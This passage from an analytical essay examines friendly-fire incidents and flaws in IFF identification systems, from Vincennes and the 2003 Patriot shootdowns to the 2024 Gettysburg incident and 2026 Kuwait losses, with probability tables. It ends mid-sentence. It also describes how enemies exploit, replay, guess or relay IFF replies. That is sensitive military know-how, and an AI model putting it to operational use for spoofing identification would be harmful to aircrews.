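Thirty years later, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* lacked information that others in its own force had. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the ship was helping to defend the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. Within about a minute, it fired one missile at each of two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile destroyed it. The other missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

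The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of intermittent IFF faults from the Navy's heavily redacted investigation, released in December 2025. The IFF picture was sometimes out of date, and the system sometimes failed to display Mode 5 replies or to match IFF information to tracks in the network that ships use to pool their radar data. These faults were all on the ship's side, so an aircraft with a working transponder could still have appeared on the *Gettysburg*'s screens without a friendly label.

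Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, should have provided a second way to recognize the jets. Its performance on the *Gettysburg* had been getting worse for weeks, and it failed completely from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time (GMT) on December 21, according to Air Force Times's report on the investigation. That outage ended more than two hours before the ship fired at about 11:25 p.m. GMT (already December 22 in the Red Sea), but investigators still counted a problem with Link 16's position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

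The ship's radar picture was poor too. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the ship fired. An E-2D Hawkeye, a plane that extends the force's radar coverage, was also having radar trouble.

As the jets were flying back, a new watch was taking over the *Gettysburg*'s combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The incoming operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. It tagged the two jets "unknown" and came to believe they were anti-ship cruise missiles. That would have been reasonable if the IFF had been working and all friendly aircraft had landed. The investigators called the problem "expectation and false belief", according to Air Force Times.

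Published accounts disagree about how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknowns. The Navy's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions only a lack of joint training, cohesion, and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up to correct a colleague or superior. The passages of the investigation that The War Zone quotes include the ship's deficient IFF and Link 16 among the reasons. The equipment faults seem to have been real causes that a better-prepared crew could have overcome.

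The investigators agreed that sailors on watch across the carrier's group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. As with the AWACS in 1994, someone had the correct identification on screen. At about the time of the first launch, the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile.

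Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so most of that delay came after the second launch, but the delay left the third jet at risk. The investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

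They put most of the blame on the ship's captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, a case of automation bias. The captain lost his command in January 2025.

The ship had little chance beforehand to learn which of its links to the rest of the group didn't work. It had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The *Gettysburg* also took no part in planning that night's strikes, and its crew did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. Other sailors had noticed the IFF faults, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George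 Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to weigh the combined risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency.

The Navy later found that the IFF fault was a software problem affecting many of its ships. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that the *Gettysburg* and many other warships use, and officials said the IFF repairs were still under way. When a fault is this widespread, a crew that asks another ship to check an unidentified contact gains little if that ship runs the same faulty software.

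### Strobes that the bomber could not see

On June 9, 2014, a US Air Force B-1B bomber dropped two bombs on a ridge in Zabul province, Afghanistan, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. US forces had marked their troops with infrared strobes, flashing lights that are visible through night-vision goggles but not to the naked eye. A strobe is a form of cooperative identification, like a transponder, but it signals without waiting for a query.

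U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) describes how the strike came about. The troops were waiting for helicopters to collect them when one group, in a valley, came under fire at 7:49 p.m. Some of its soldiers climbed a ridge to shoot back. News of the move did not effectively reach the ground commander or the controller directing the bomber by radio. The bomber's crew then reported muzzle flashes about 150 meters from the group's known position. The flashes came from the soldiers on the ridge.

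The controller asked whether the crew could see any infrared strobes, and the crew answered that it could not. The crew was looking through a Sniper pod, a targeting sensor that the investigation found "technologically incapable" of detecting such strobes, so the crew would have given the same answer whether the people on the ridge were friends or enemies. But the crew and the American team on the ground both thought the pod could detect strobes, and took the answer as evidence that no friends were there.

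The controller's targeting instructions put the nearest friendly troops 300 meters west of the target. The position that the group had reported was about 150 meters southeast of it. The ground commander approved the strike as self-defense. The bomber took about 21 minutes and four passes to drop its bombs. (The investigation also gives the time of impact as 9:21 p.m., an hour too late to fit its own account.)

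The pilots' night-vision goggles could show the strobes only within 7,000 meters, according to Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014). The bomber was flying a five-mile orbit around the troops. If five miles was the radius, the strobes were more than 8,000 meters away, beyond the goggles' range.

The U.S. Air Force's public statement, *Investigation report findings released* (2014), attributed the deaths to communication breakdowns and misunderstandings. Central Command also concluded that the team could have avoided the deaths by following standard procedures and communicating effectively. An accurate report of the soldiers' position should have prevented the strike, whatever the pod could detect. But strobes are most useful as a backup when position reports are wrong, and here that backup could not have worked.

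B-1 crews pointed out that the limitation was in the pod, not their bomber, according to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018). The Air Force also used the pod on F-15E and F-16 fighters and the A-10 attack aircraft, so they had the same limitation. It had requested the pod for urgent use in 2006, yet eight years later everyone with a leading role in the operation believed that the pod could detect strobes, according to Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident*.

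### Telling a missing reply from a broken check

A friend's valid credential can protect it only if the two sides' equipment is compatible. The pod was not compatible with the strobes, nor were the F-15s' radios with the Black Hawks'. Both sides also need current codes. In Mode 1, an outdated code produces a visibly wrong reply, which might prompt someone to ask why. In Mode 4, transponders ignore invalid interrogations. If a clerical error left an interrogator with an expired key, it would get no reply from any friend with the current key, and all of them would look like possible enemies.

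The reply then has to appear on a working display, beside the right track. Finally, the crew needs an alarm for when the check itself has stopped working, because that changes what a missing reply means.

The effect is easy to calculate. As before, let *f* be the fraction of friends that fail to reply, and suppose that enemies never give a valid reply. Now let *b* be the chance that the checking equipment is broken without its crew knowing, so that it shows no reply from anyone. A friend will appear silent if the checker is broken, or if the checker works and the friend's transponder does not:

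P(no reply shown, given friend) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

An enemy always appears silent, so a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is an enemy by 1 divided by this number. The table gives that factor for some illustrative values.

| Chance of an unnoticed fault in the checker | 1% of friends fail to reply | 0.1% of friends fail to reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
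| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect checker, making transponders ten times as reliable makes a missing reply ten times stronger as evidence. If there is a 5 percent chance of an unnoticed fault in the checker, the same improvement only raises the factor from 17 to 20, and no transponder could raise it further. At that point, money spent on detecting faults in the checker does much more good than money spent on better transponders. The last row describes the bomber's pod. Its factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the crew's report of no strobes should not have changed anyone's mind.

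A faulty transponder usually prevents one friendly aircraft from being identified, but a faulty interrogator can affect all of them at once. This makes the interrogator fault more dangerous, but also easier to notice. If several aircraft that the crew has already identified by other means also seem to stop answering, the interrogator is most likely at fault. A crew can test for this deliberately by interrogating an aircraft it already knows is friendly. The *Gettysburg*'s own helicopter was landing on the ship shortly before the shooting and might have been used for this test if its transponder was on. Passing the test is less reassuring when faults are intermittent, as they were on the *Gettysburg*, because the system can fail again minutes later.

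The display can also show the crew whether a target failed to answer or the interrogator could not read its answer. If the screen marks both cases "unknown", the crew cannot tell which occurred. With a separate label for "not checked", the crew would know to look for other evidence. Software can have the same defect. If an AI agent looks someone up on a protection allowlist and gets an empty result, the person may not be on the list, or the list may have failed to load. An agent that cannot tell these apart may treat everyone on the list as unprotected whenever the lookup fails.

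An alarm helps only if it reaches the people who make the decisions. Several sailors on the *Gettysburg* knew that its IFF often failed, but the next watch still took over believing that it worked. A warning that stays on the screen until someone repairs the fault would reach the next watch more reliably than one that depends on a sailor's memory.

Nothing in the pod was broken, so a self-test would have passed and no alarm would have helped the bomber's crew. A trial against a strobe on a training range would have shown at once that the pod could not detect strobes, and the manual could have included a line about it. *Why not the B-1 instead of the A-10* (waveshaper and Harpy, 2014), an aviation forum thread, links to the news and the investigation. It includes a passage, apparently from the investigation, which describes the belief that the pod could detect strobes as "pervasive" among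 aircrews, controllers and ground units. According to the passage, the relevant publications did not mention the limitation.

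## Targets sorted into the wrong class

An air defense crew has to classify and identify an object on its radar. Classification means deciding what kind of thing it is, such as a fighter, an airliner or a ballistic missile. Identification means deciding whose it is. IFF helps only with identification, and a crew may skip that step because some classifications seem to settle whose the object is.

Any ballistic missile heading for coalition troops during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had to be Iraqi, so a crew that correctly recognized one did not need to ask whose it was. Missiles also carry no transponders, so once a crew believes it is watching a missile, the lack of an IFF reply seems to confirm that belief.

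Putting a target in the wrong class was especially dangerous with the Patriot because its job in that war was to stop missiles, not aircraft. The label on the screen therefore strongly influenced whether a crew would fire. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the label also determined the weapon, with a battery using the newer PAC-3 interceptor against targets classed as ballistic missiles and the older PAC-2 against other classes. The system had labeled Tornado ZG710 an anti-radiation missile. Less than two weeks later, Patriot crews mistook another friendly jet for a missile.

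Software can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI agent consults a protection allowlist before it changes anyone's account, but not before it deletes what it takes to be test data. If the agent misclassifies a real account as test data, even a complete list won't protect that account.

### The F/A-18 over Karbala

On April 2, 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defense command center, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the jet. Its crew also mistook the jet for a missile and decided it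 was aimed at them and the unit they were defending. The command center ordered the launch of two interceptors, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the summary, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". How much confidence was justified depends on whether the errors were independent. Suppose each battery always recognizes a real missile but wrongly classes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If the two batteries' errors are independent, the second report multiplies the odds of a real missile by 1,000. If a tenth of the errors have a cause that fools both batteries, it multiplies the odds by only about 10. If every error has such a cause, the second report adds no evidence. The two batteries used the same kind of radar, and the command center had heard from the first battery before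 making its own judgment, so the three opinions were probably far from independent.

The summary did not explain how anyone mistook a plane for a much faster missile. It found that soldiers had violated the procedures for preparing to launch but gave no details, according to the NBC News story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

The best-known explanation is Theodore Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that two Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft could create a false target, or ghost. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If a second radar's pulse bounces off the aircraft and arrives slightly after the first radar's own echo, the first radar may treat it as an echo of its own pulse from something farther away. In Postol's example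 the delay is 0.1 milliseconds, in which a radio wave travels 30 kilometers. The radar halves this to account for the round trip, so the ghost appears roughly 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft, with a correction for the two radars' different distances from it. Because the radar is looking upward, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol argued that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the batteries, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

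Other evidence makes interference between radars plausible. The Army's history of the war acknowledged that electronic signals had interfered with one another and that this could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. The television station CBS-11, whose news team had been with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, reported hundreds of false missile tracks. Signals from radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars had also produced false targets on Patriot screens earlier, before and during the 1991 war, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Software changes and makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars eventually solved that problem.

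None of this proves that a ghost track caused White's death. Postol worked from estimated battery positions, and CBS-11's report that the Tornado had also appeared as a ballistic missile contradicts the British inquiry. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, treats the ghost tracks as established but cites Postol's guess as evidence. If the theory is right, an IFF reply from the F/A-18 might not have helped, because it would have come from the aircraft, many kilometers from the track that the crews were trying to identify.

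Training may have made the mistake easier to make. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The briefing also described exercises in which so many interrogators queried the same transponders that they overloaded them. Adding radars and interrogators to an area can therefore make both classification and identification worse.

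### Iran Air Flight 655

A missile has no crew or anything else aboard that anyone wants to spare. Mistaking an airliner for a military aircraft is different from confusing an aircraft with a missile, because airliners and military planes are both aircraft and may both carry transponders.

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published its report as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

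The airliner's transponder was giving its civilian reply, but the *Vincennes*' crew associated a military code with the aircraft. The military code would have carried more weight with a worried crew. Military aircraft can also answer in the civilian mode, so a civilian reply doesn't rule out a fighter. An airliner has no reason to send a military code, so such a code is strong evidence of a military aircraft if it came from the target in question, but this one did not. A reply attached to the wrong aircraft can do more harm than no reply, because it looks like positive evidence.

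The crew also believed that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated this and other errors in the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with Fogarty's findings:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's investigation |
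|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the correct altitude and showed the aircraft climbing. The error arose somewhere between the computer and the officers deciding whether to fire.

Ding discusses two ways this could have happened. One involves track numbers, the labels that a radar system gives to targets. The *Vincennes* had labeled the airliner 4474, while another American ship, the *Sides*, had entered it as 4131. In Captain Kristen Dotterway's reconstruction, Aegis automatically switched the airliner to 4131, and 4474 then became the label of a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked for the latest altitude of 4474 would have received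 accurate readings of the Navy aircraft's descent. Dotterway thought Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it reassigned a number.

The other possibility is that someone read the target's range as its altitude. The range of an approaching aircraft falls steadily even while the aircraft climbs. The Aegis display did not show how fast a target was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for the display to show this rate. He acknowledges that managers had some good reasons to resist. Display space was limited, operators already had a lot to read, and the radar's beam width would have made the rate hard to calculate accurately.

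Congress and the Navy favored a psychological explanation, that the crew expected an Iranian attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation. Ding argues that later research has undermined this explanation and points instead to information overload and awkward displays. The two explanations seem compatible, since a crew that expects an attack is less likely to question a falling number. The Pentagon responded to both by promising to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. It disciplined nobody, and its leaders said that Iran bore a heavy responsibility for the deaths.

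### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. In the foreword to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the prime minister writes that Canadian intelligence showed an Iranian missile was responsible, and that Iran admitted this only after Canada had announced it.

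Iran's civil aviation authority then investigated its own country's forces, which is a reason to read its findings with care. According to Ahram Online's *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash*, the authority's final report concluded that the conduct of the flight played no part in the battery's mistake. That conclusion is probably reliable, because an Iranian agency had nothing to gain from it. The authority has more of an interest in the report's emphasis on the battery's operator, which draws attention away from more senior officials.

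According to the authority's earlier factual report, someone failed to follow the procedure for aligning the battery's radar, which left it with a 107-degree error and "initiated a hazard chain" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). The battery was a Tor-M1, a tracked short-range missile system. Binnie (2020), writing for the defense publisher Janes, notes that the crew saw the airliner approaching on a false bearing, which the Iranian report gives as 52 degrees in its text and 56 on its map.

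The 107-degree error made both the aircraft's position and its heading wrong on the crew's screen. Correct readings might have shown the crew that the aircraft had taken off from Tehran's main airport. The aircraft's pilots could not have known about the error or corrected it.

The battery had recently moved, and its crew had not reoriented it properly. According to the Jersey Evening Post's account of the factual report, the crew then failed to reach its command center, judged the airliner a threat and fired twice without approval. Iranian forces were expecting an American counterstrike, and the newspaper says they appear to have mistaken the aircraft for a missile. The factual report does not acknowledge this. The summary of the final report blames an operator who mistook the airliner for a hostile target, without specifying what kind.

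According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, the final report also concluded that the measures meant to reduce the risk to civilian flights were ineffective because nobody had anticipated such an error. Iran could have closed its airspace to airliners while its air defenses were on alert, which would have worked whatever the crew believed. An annex to the Canadian analysis covers the competing explanations for why Iran did not close it.

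Neither airliner could have identified itself as a friend, because neither was on the shooter's side. Civilian aircraft are protected because they are civilian, whichever country they come from, so their safety depends on correct classification. The signs of a civilian flight include a civilian transponder reply, a published route and a steady climb away from an airport, but all of these are easy to imitate, and a crew that fears a trick can dismiss them. Giving airliners military keys would not solve this, because every country's airlines would need them, including the enemy's.

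### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on March 1, 2026 (early on March 2 in Kuwait), during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM's statement does not specify whether the "air defenses" were missile batteries or fighters.

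The War Zone (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, citing three unnamed people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. The War Zone could not confirm this but found it consistent with the visible damage to one of the jets and the survival of all three crews, which suggested small missiles fired from behind. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the Americans might have had no warning. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show the Kuwaiti pilot firing from close enough to identify the target by eye. If the footage is genuine, the shootdown is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

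The fighter account is less certain than repetition has made it seem. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) had stated it as fact. But the October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses only to friendly fire and cites only Central Command's March statement.

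As of early December 2026, neither country appears to have published findings from an investigation, and no one has established that IFF contributed to the incident. It is also unclear what the shooter thought the F-15Es were, so the incident may not have been a misclassification. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. But a former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even if the F-15Es had their transponders off, that would not have justified firing at aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

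Central Command has released even less about the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a wrong class, a wrong identity or a weapon that went to the wrong target.

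### What a better classifier could fix

Operational tests before the 2003 war showed that the Patriot's automatic logic put some targets in the wrong class, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. Developers tried for years to improve classification with technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence and noncooperative target recognition, but the system and its crew together still did not classify targets reliably enough.

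Narrower criteria would probably have prevented the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, which met a definition of anti-radiation missiles much broader than the Iraqi threat required. They might not have prevented the shootdown of the F/A-18. If Postol is right, the batteries were tracking a false target that moved like a ballistic missile, and any criteria loose enough to include real missiles would have included it. Preventing that error would require radars that can reject one another's pulses.

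The data on the *Vincennes* were correct, so a classifier that read the altitude directly could have shown the officers that the supposed attacker was climbing, though it might also have used the military code that the crew had wrongly attached to the airliner. In Iran, the radar's 107-degree error would have affected a classifier that relied on position. One that relied on speed or climb rate might have identified the aircraft as an airliner, since an error in the radar's heading doesn't change either measurement.

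Narrower criteria also risk missing real threats. Cruise missiles fly low under power and can maneuver, so radar crews can confuse them with aircraft. A rule strict enough to spare every aircraft would tend to spare cruise missiles too. Patriots shot down none of the cruise missiles that Iraq fired in 2003, and according to the Army's history, more such attacks might have forced a change of tactics. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would also miss any that intelligence had overlooked. Waiting for more data before choosing a class takes time, and Patriot crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets.

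A rough calculation shows how few misses would cancel the benefit. Suppose that narrower criteria had prevented both Patriot shootdowns in 2003, saving three lives, but had missed a share *s* of the nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. If each missed missile would have killed *D* people on average, the narrower criteria save lives overall only if:

9 × *s* × *D* < 3, or *s* < 1 / (3 × *D*)

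| Average deaths per missed missile | Largest share of missiles the criteria could miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 28 | 1.2% |

The last row uses the death toll from a single Scud that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991. That figure is pessimistic as an average, because most missiles don't hit a crowded building, and several of the Iraqi cruise missile attacks in 2003 caused no casualties. But commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, which could have made a single missed missile much worse. The calculation also counts only deaths, leaving out other losses such as the cost of the aircraft and lost trust between the allies.

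Testing could not easily show that new criteria met the strictest of these limits. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier misses fewer than 1.2 percent of missiles, testers would have to show it about 250 and see it recognize every one. In fiscal 2013, the Patriot's flight tests included intercepts of seven targets, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The Army therefore has to rely heavily on simulation, and DOT&E was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the simulations. It also wanted the Army to test the Patriot in exercises with many types of aircraft, which would show how often the system mistakes a friend for a threat.

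An upgrade that helps overall can still make some errors more common. DOT&E found that a new version of the Patriot's software performed better than the old one against some threats and worse against others. The details are secret, so it is not clear whether the way the software classifies targets was the reason. A crew that knows only that its software has improved may trust it more, even against the threats it now handles worse.

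A perfect classifier would have prevented both Patriot shootdowns in 2003, because the crews were supposed to be stopping missiles and would have seen that their targets were aircraft. It would help less in the wars the Defense Science Board expected, in which Patriot crews would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time and would need to know whose aircraft they were looking at. Kuwait and the United States both fly the F/A-18, so correctly identifying a jet as an F/A-18 would not show which country it belonged to.

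## Copied, relayed and exploited replies

The earlier calculations assumed that no enemy ever gives a valid reply. An enemy would gain a lot by giving one, and a valid reply is weaker evidence that the sender is friendly than a crew might think.

In *Protocols*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Anderson (2020) gives the example of an interrogator that sends out a random number and, within 20 milliseconds, receives the same number correctly encrypted with the secret key. Radio waves travel about 3,730 miles in that time, out and back, so something that holds the key must be less than 1,900 miles away. To conclude more, the crew must assume that its own equipment did not produce the reply and that every copy of the key is in trustworthy equipment that works properly. Even then, the reply might not have come from the aircraft on the screen, and it does not show who is flying that aircraft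 or what they intend.

### Transponders that gave aircraft away

An enemy can also exploit IFF without imitating anyone, by sending the question and locating whatever answers. This works at long range because a transponder transmits with its own power. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance but a transponder's reply only with the square, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength and the reply to a quarter.

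According to Anderson, decrypted German messages showed in January 1944 that German air defenses were interrogating the transponders of British and American bombers to plot the aircraft at twice the normal radar range.

IFF also helped the Germans at shorter range. From July 1943, British bombers dropped strips of metal foil, known as Window, that filled German radar screens with false echoes. On the first night, 746 bombers bound for Hamburg created echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. But foil does not transmit, so the Germans could pick out the real bombers by their IFF signals, as O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* describes.

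It is hard to know how many bombers were lost because of IFF. Bomber Command lost 1,047 aircraft between November 1943 and March 1944, but the Germans were also tracking the bombers' navigation radar and the radar that warned of fighters behind them. The general in charge of the German night defenses later called the navigation radar the most reliable basis for plotting the bombers' courses, so IFF was probably not the Germans' main source of tracking information.

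Bomber crews had orders to switch off their IFF over enemy territory, but one transponder left on could reveal a whole formation. If each of 700 pilots has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving it on, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is 99.9 percent. Some experts thought this so dangerous that they advocated abandoning IFF.

The British used the same trick on German night fighters. A device called Perfectos triggered the German transponder, the FuG 25A Erstling, and showed the direction the reply came from. According to Martin Streetly's account in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), No. 169 Squadron first flew with Perfectos on November 27, 1944, and used it until the end of December. It found the first version's direction finding unsatisfactory, but other squadrons received later versions.

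In the Vietnam War, American equipment called QRC-248 triggered replies from the SRO-2, a Soviet-made transponder in North Vietnamese MiG fighters. By 1972, a few US Air Force F-4 fighters carried a similar system, Combat Tree. It could detect a replying MiG 50 to 60 nautical miles away, according to *QRC 248 and Combat Tree AN APX 81*, a forum thread citing a book on the air war. The F-4's Sparrow missile could hit targets beyond visual range, but crews had largely stopped using it that way because they could not tell whose aircraft they were firing at. Combat Tree gave them positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, which a force's own IFF cannot provide.

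A contributor to the thread thinks that the North Vietnamese almost certainly came to distrust the SRO-2. Several American pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they had switched off their own Mark XII transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Despite Mark XII's encrypted mode, they feared that an enemy's question, or even a friendly one, would trigger a reply that gave them away. Switching off a transponder makes a friendly aircraft look unidentified, which increases the risk of friendly fire.

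### Copied and guessed replies

Early IFF systems identified friends with a serial number or a "code of the day", according to a later chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering*. Any enemy who heard such a code could repeat it. Car makers made the same mistake decades later with remote keys that broadcast a fixed number. Around 1995, thieves began to use devices that recorded the number and played it back. The manufacturers responded by lengthening the number from 16 to 32 bits and advertising more than four billion codes. The longer codes were harder to guess, but thieves could still record and replay them.

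The remedy is to put a new random number in every question, which makes old replies useless. This protects the interrogator better than the transponder. The interrogator generated the number, so it can check that the reply is new, but the transponder can't check that the question is new and may still answer a recorded one.

A transponder could keep a record of old questions to detect repeats, but a short record would miss some. An early prepaid electricity meter in South Africa checked only that each code differed from the one before, so customers could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them indefinitely.

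Another solution is to change codes so quickly that a recorded question expires before an enemy can use it. The US Navy flight-tested a system that did this, called TACIT, in the late 1960s. The method requires every interrogator and transponder in the area to have synchronized clocks.

An enemy who cannot copy a reply might still guess it. In Mode 4, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Longer replies would force the radar to send pulses less often and make it less accurate, so Mark XII instead sends 12 to 20 challenges in a row. The original display plotted each reply by its distance from the expected one, so a friend's replies clustered near the center of the screen while an enemy's guesses scattered.

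The crew still has to decide how many correct replies are enough. The table shows the results for 12 questions, assuming each guess or lost reply is independent.

| Correct replies required | Chance that a guessing enemy passes | Chance that a friend passes if 5% of its replies are lost | Chance that a friend passes if 30% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 1 in 280 trillion | 54% | 1.4% |
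| 9 of 12 | 1 in 370 million | 99.8% | 49% |
| 6 of 12 | 1 in 25,000 | Over 99.99% | 96% |

Requiring every reply to be correct would reject nearly half of the friends with a fairly good connection, for almost no benefit, because requiring only half to be correct still stops nearly every guesser. The threshold matters most for friends with a poor connection, as the Black Hawks over northern Iraq may have had. Mountains or the aircraft's own wings can block several replies in a row, so the friends' real results would probably be worse.

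### Relayed replies

Encryption does not stop an enemy from passing messages between two people who both hold the key. The mathematician John Conway observed that anyone can get at least a draw against a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two grandmasters at once, one as white and the other as black, and relaying their moves. An enemy can relay IFF signals without the key in the same way that this player can relay moves without understanding chess.

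Anderson illustrates this with the "MIG-in-the-middle" story, which came from a South African Air Force officer. In the late 1980s, South Africa was fighting Angolan and Cuban forces in southern Angola. According to the officer, several Cuban MiGs waited there until South African bombers attacked a target in Angola, then flew openly toward the South African air defenses. The MiGs relayed the defenses' IFF challenge to Angolan batteries, which transmitted it to the bombers. The batteries then relayed the bombers' correct replies to the MiGs, which sent them to the defenses, flew through and bombed a South African camp in northern Namibia.

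The attack may never have happened. After the first edition of the textbook came out, a former officer in South Africa's communications security agency told Anderson that the country's IFF did not yet use cryptography and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. If so, the bombers would have given no answers to relay, and any trick must have been simpler. The third edition keeps the story but includes the objection and calls the story part of the folklore. Anderson adds that others described similar tricks as significant in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East, but gives no details.

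The story is sometimes repeated without these doubts. A University of Cambridge (2025) lecture presents the attack as fact and dates it to the late 1990s, after South Africa had given up Namibia and moved to majority rule. Because it rests on one unnamed officer's word against another's, the story is useful for explaining relays but is weak evidence that one succeeded in war.

Relay attacks on cars are better documented. Some cars unlock when the key comes near, without anyone pressing a button. A thief can put one relay device near the owner's front door and another beside the car, which lets the key and the car communicate as if they were close together. Vehicle thefts in the UK rose 56 percent in 2017 and another 9 percent in 2018. Relays were only part of the reason, since about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved plugging a device into the car's diagnostic port.

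Timing can expose a relay because the extra distance takes extra time. If the friend whose answer the enemy borrows is a distance *d* from the enemy's aircraft, and *c* is the speed of light, then:

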